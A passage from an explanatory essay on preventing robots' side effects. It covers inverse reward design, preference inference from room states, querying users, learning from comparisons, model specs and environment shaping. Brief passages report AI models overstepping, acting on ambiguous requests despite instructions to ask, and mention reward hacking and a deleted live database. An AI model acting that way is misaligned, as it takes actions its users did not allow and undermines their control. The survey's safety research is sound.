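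If the robot minimizes expected cost, a 50% probability that the rug matters puts the expected cost of crossing at 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 30, so it goes around. If it had started with a probability of 10%, the expected cost would be 22 and it would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. It draws several rewards from the probabilities above and chooses the trajectory that does best under the least favourable one. If the draw includes the reward that penalizes crossing the rug, the robot goes around.

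The worst case can be taken once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. The step-by-step version was more reliable in tests, because a single sampled reward only has to assign a low value to one kind of ground at a time. The whole-trajectory version is also harder to plan with, because its reward may not be a sum of rewards for each step.

In tests of inverse reward design, the designer had a map of dirt and grass in mind, but the robot had to cross maps that were 5% lava. The robot using this method entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was likely to meet at least one lava square that the classifier had labelled as a target. The inference in inverse reward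 design also became harder, because the classified terrain was no longer a linear function of the raw numbers.

Inverse reward design can therefore protect against a harm nobody foresaw, if the cause was missing from the test environment. But if the rug was there and the designer didn't think about dirt, the robot infers that dirtying the rug is allowed, as in the second row of the table. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unforeseen things that would be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

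### The state people have left the room in

A room that people have used for years contains information about what they want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, have the robot consider what people could have done before it arrived. For each possible set of preferences θ, it calculates

p(s<sub>0</sub> | θ) = Σ<sub>past</sub> p(past, s<sub>0</sub> | θ)

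which is the probability that a person with those preferences would have left the room in its present state s<sub>0</sub>. The sum covers every past trajectory that ends in s<sub>0</sub>. The robot looks for the θ that makes this probability highest, and adds the resulting reward to its stated one.

Suppose the owner has pushed five boxes across the room and the rug is still clean. An owner who didn't care about the rug might avoid it on 30% of trips, and one who did care on 95%. The probability of five clean trips is 0.3<sup>5</sup> = 0.002 for the owner who doesn't care and 0.95<sup>5</sup> = 0.77 for the one who does, so the clean rug is strong evidence that the owner cares.

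Shah and colleagues compared this method in small gridworlds with a penalty for any deviation from the starting state and with relative reachability. They tuned the weight of the added term relative to the stated reward for every method.

| Test | Penalty for any deviation | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | passes | passes | passes |
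| The same, with a toy train moving about | fails | passes | passes |
| Pick apples when the stated reward is zero | fails | fails | passes |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries when the stated task is only to reach a door | fails | fails | passes |
| Avoid a vase that the owner never had reason to go near | passes | passes | fails |

In the train test, the deviation penalty made the robot break the train immediately to keep the train in the same place. In the battery test, under both penalties, picking up a battery counted as a side effect, although the owner wanted the train to run. The robot that inferred preferences saw that one battery was gone and the train was working, and kept supplying batteries.

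The last test shows the main weakness. The owner's usual route went nowhere near the vase, so the fact that it was intact was no evidence that the owner cared about it, and the robot walked through the vase. When the robot didn't know where the owner had started, it considered every possible starting point and avoided the vase, because some of the imagined routes passed close to it.

This method can find a preference that no designer thought of, provided people acted on it and left a trace. It has no such trace to use in the splashing car case, because a street looks much the same after the puddles dry. It also misses things people value but didn't bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere, an example from Shah and colleagues. They gave their robot an exact model of how its world behaved and hand-written features, including one for broken vases, so the designer had already supplied part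 of the answer.

### Asking which things may change

The robot could also ask the user which features of its environment it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a state into free ones, which the robot may change, locked ones, which it may not, and unknown ones. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. It plans with a linear program over occupancy measures, like the one for learned controllers, and sets the occupancy to zero for any state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.

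To avoid asking about every feature, the robot first works out which answers could affect its plan. It finds the best route if every unknown feature were free to change, locks the features that this route would change, finds the next best route, and so on. In one example, this leaves a carpet, a door and two boxes to ask about. The robot never asks about a third box or another door, because no best route would disturb them, whatever the answers about the other features.

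If the user will answer only a limited number of questions, the robot picks those with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better it could have done by asking something else. Suppose our robot can also take a 22-step route if it moves a chair, and may ask one question.

| Question | Worst case | Steps after this question | Steps after the other question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
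| May I dirty the rug? | rug locked, chair free | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| May I move the chair? | rug free, chair locked | 24 | 20 | 4 |

The robot can ask about features the objective leaves out, such as the rug. Zhang, Durfee and Singh prove that their faster search always finds a question with the smallest maximum regret. In 1,500 random grids with ten carpets each, its advantage over choosing features greedily was largest when many carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few.

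That version assumes the robot already has one safe route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with rooms where it has none. Suppose every route crosses the rug and then requires the robot to move a chair or open a door. The robot assigns a 50% chance to the rug being free, and a 60% chance each to the chair and the door.

The robot wants to find a safe route or prove that there isn't one, with as few questions as possible. It therefore lists the smallest sets of features that would block every route if they were all locked. Here those sets are {rug} and {chair, door}. One of their two scoring rules gives each feature f the score

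P(f is free) × (share of blocking sets that contain f) + P(f is locked) × (share of routes that change f)

The rug scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, while the chair and the door each score 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5. The robot therefore asks about the rug first and needs 1.7 questions on average. If it started with the chair or the door because they are most likely to be free, it would need 2.24. In grids with up to 14 carpets, the scoring rules came close to the best possible strategy with far less computation.

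If the answers rule out every route, the robot stops and tells the user. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that such methods don't suit a user who would rather have a slightly dirty rug than go without the box.

Locking by default protects the rug even if nobody has thought about dirt, but only if the robot's model includes the rug's cleanliness and predicts that the box will change it. Yes-or-no answers are also too simple for some rules. A passenger who allows one fast crossing per trip couldn't answer "may I splash people?" unless the state included a count of crossings. Zhang, Durfee and Singh do discuss one rule about timing, under which the robot may open a door if it closes it by the end.

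### One score learned from comparisons

A stated reward and a tidy room are both evidence about the same hidden preferences. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats such evidence as a person's choice from a set of options, and the robot infers the reward that would make that choice sensible. In learning from comparisons, the options are two runs of the robot, and a model learns to predict which one people prefer using a single score that combines side effects and speed.

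This saves the designer from setting a penalty weight, a slack or a threshold. It also lets people express trade-offs they have never put into words. If the model scores whole trajectories instead of adding up scores for individual actions, it can represent a rule such as "one fast crossing per trip".

But a single score can leave the trade-off uncertain. Suppose the owner prefers a clean 24-step run to a dirty 20-step one, and prefers the dirty 20-step run to a clean 40-step one. Any penalty for dirt between 4 and 20 steps fits both preferences. In a new room where avoiding the rug takes 12 extra steps, the robot could cross the rug or go around it, depending on which penalty in that range the model uses. With a separate limit of "no dirt", the robot goes around the rug as long as the slack allows 12 steps, and the owner can change either limit without judging any more runs.

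In a 2026 navigation test by Li and colleagues, a robot that learned costs from comparisons alone exceeded its limit on average, but stayed under it when each run was also labeled safe or unsafe. People can't always supply that label, however, because, as *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out, their preferences often mix safety with other aims.

Comparisons can reveal a harm that the designer didn't foresee, but only after the robot has caused it in some run and a rater has noticed. If raters watch a video that ends before the owner finds the stain, they will prefer the faster run.

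### Norms in prose

Developers of language models also write down what they expect. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the Spec's five values is minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that a model should stay within fixed safety limits and consider what harm its actions could foreseeably cause.

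Earlier OpenAI texts mention side effects by name. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, ask questions where appropriate, and control side effects so that mistakes do less damage. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published before the latest version, describes agents that fill in missing details on their own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

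Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the constitution's principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to rules. They write that rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate, but often don't cover the situations that arise. Judgement is less predictable but can adapt to new situations. They reserve firm rules mainly for cases where errors would be very harmful, judgement may not be reliable enough, or flexibility would invite manipulation. Deleting a company's only copy of its data seems to meet at least the first condition.

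A robot that runs on a language model could apply a norm about foreseeable consequences to the rug even if the norm doesn't mention rugs, because the model has learned from human writing that boxes can be dirty and that people like clean rugs. This approach has an advantage over the other methods, which need a feature, a trace or an answer for each harm. It covers harms that the developer didn't foresee but that other people have written about. It doesn't help when the model lacks a local fact, such as which database is the live one.

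Prose instructions also don't specify how much effort avoiding a side effect is worth, such as whether the robot should take four extra steps, or even forty, to keep a rug clean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers and so giving little guidance in difficult cases.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always comply. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reported that early adherence tests showed progress over time and areas that still needed work.

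Behavioural benchmarks provide more direct evidence, although they don't test compliance with either document. The models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* often acted on ambiguous requests despite explicit instructions to ask first. Qu and colleagues found that the same Claude model overstepped far more often in one coding tool than in another that asked the user before continuing. The model's training was presumably the same in both, so the software around a model can matter much more than the norms it has learned.

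### Moving the rug

The owner could also leave the robot as it is and change the room. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. A person, whom they call the designer of the environment, has a list of possible modifications and their costs. The procedure is as follows:

1. The robot plans its task without regard to side effects and shows the person some sample runs.
2. The person works out the robot's policy from the samples and estimates the harm. If it is within their tolerance, they stop.
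3. Otherwise, they pick the most useful modification, assuming for the moment that the robot's behaviour won't change.
4. The robot plans again in the modified room. If it can no longer do the task within its slack, the person discards the modification. They then return to step 2, and try the next modification if necessary.

The search ends when the harm is tolerable, the list runs out or no remaining modification is worth its cost. The person keeps the version of the room with the least harm. The usefulness of a modification ω in room E, given the robot's policy π, is

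U(ω) = R<sub>N</sub>(π, E) − R<sub>N</sub>(π, E<sub>ω</sub>) − C(E, ω)

where R<sub>N</sub> is the penalty for side effects, E<sub>ω</sub> is the modified room and C is the cost of the change. Suppose the rug has 20 squares, the robot dirties four of them, and each dirty square has a penalty of 5. In the published tests, removing a rug cost 0.4 per unit of area and most other changes cost 0.2. Removing our rug would be worth 20 − 8 = 12, and covering it with a protective sheet would be worth 20 − 4 = 16, so the owner covers it.

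The sheet also doesn't make the task take longer, because the robot's model contains nothing about rugs and its plan stays the same. Saisubramanian and colleagues call such a change policy-preserving, and prove that a change is policy-preserving if it affects only features that the robot's plan doesn't depend on.

In the box-pushing tests, the person had 24 possible modifications, and the robot had no slack. After at most five sample runs, the person found a policy-preserving change that prevented the side effects. A shortlist of three dissimilar modifications worked about as well as the full list and halved the number to evaluate. In the driving tests, the harm came from driving fast through potholes. The options included filling potholes and lowering the speed limit, and the car had a slack of 25%. Trying every modification prevented all side effects after ten sample runs, while a shortlist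 of four only reduced them.

Learning from feedback failed in both tasks, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. The robot's state didn't include rugs, and the car's didn't include potholes, so neither could learn what caused the harm. The robot also had no slack to avoid it.

Shaping can deal with a side effect that the robot cannot avoid. If rug covers the whole floor, every route crosses it, so no penalty or constraint will help, but covering the rug with a sheet will. Shaping can also deal with non-Markovian side effects, because R<sub>N</sub> applies to the robot's whole policy. Nobody has to divide the harm among individual actions, and the robot doesn't need to remember what it has done.

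On the two-puddle road, for example, the city could fill the hole where puddle A forms. The car would then meet at most one puddle, so it couldn't break the rule. If crossing the filled hole fast still costs 1, the average driving cost is ½ × 1 + 1 = 1.5. This equals the average for a car that ignores the rule and is lower than the 2.0 for a car that obeys it with one bit of memory. The published experiments didn't include such a case, since a single action could cause the harm in both tasks.

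People can use this procedure only if they control the surroundings. A passenger, for example, can't resurface a street the way an owner can cover a rug. A permanent change may also get in the way of other robots or later tasks. And people have to recognise a harm before they can compare remedies, so the procedure doesn't help with unforeseen harms. Broader changes can. Replit separated its development databases from the live ones, and Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours. Both changes limited the damage from many different mistakes without anyone having to predict a particular one.

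### Is this a separate problem from learning what people want?

The basic argument against treating side effects separately is that a robot that knew everything its owner wanted would already know how much the owner minds a dirty rug, so it would need no special method. Whether a change is a side effect depends on what somebody wants. In the battery test, two methods that ignored those wishes let the train run down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that one inference procedure reduced both side effects and reward hacking, in which a robot scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward. They see both as consequences of a badly specified reward. Methods that start without information about people's wishes also tend to be given some later, through a tuned weight, a list of other people's goals or a set of labels.

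The argument for separation is that no robot has that complete knowledge, and what it has learned will contain errors. A default of leaving things alone is useful where the robot has learned nothing. The robot that inferred its owner's preferences had no evidence about the distant vase and walked through it, while the two penalties protected the vase without needing such evidence.

Shah and colleagues suggest dividing the learned preferences into the task a person was doing and the conditions they kept to while doing it, such as not breaking vases. Different people in a house have different tasks but share most of those conditions, so a robot that learned the conditions once could reuse them for every new task. A single score for "push this box quickly and cleanly" would have to be learned again for each task. Shah and colleagues didn't test this division, and someone would still have to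 decide what the robot should do when a new task conflicts with a learned condition.

The tests with the vase and the batteries suggest that people's judgements are the better source for what counts as harm, and that while those judgements are incomplete, they are better applied as a limit separate from the task reward. Srivastava and colleagues' controller already combines the two. It learns what is harmful from people's labels, and the planner applies the result as a separate threshold, so it can't choose a faster route that causes more splashing than the user accepts.
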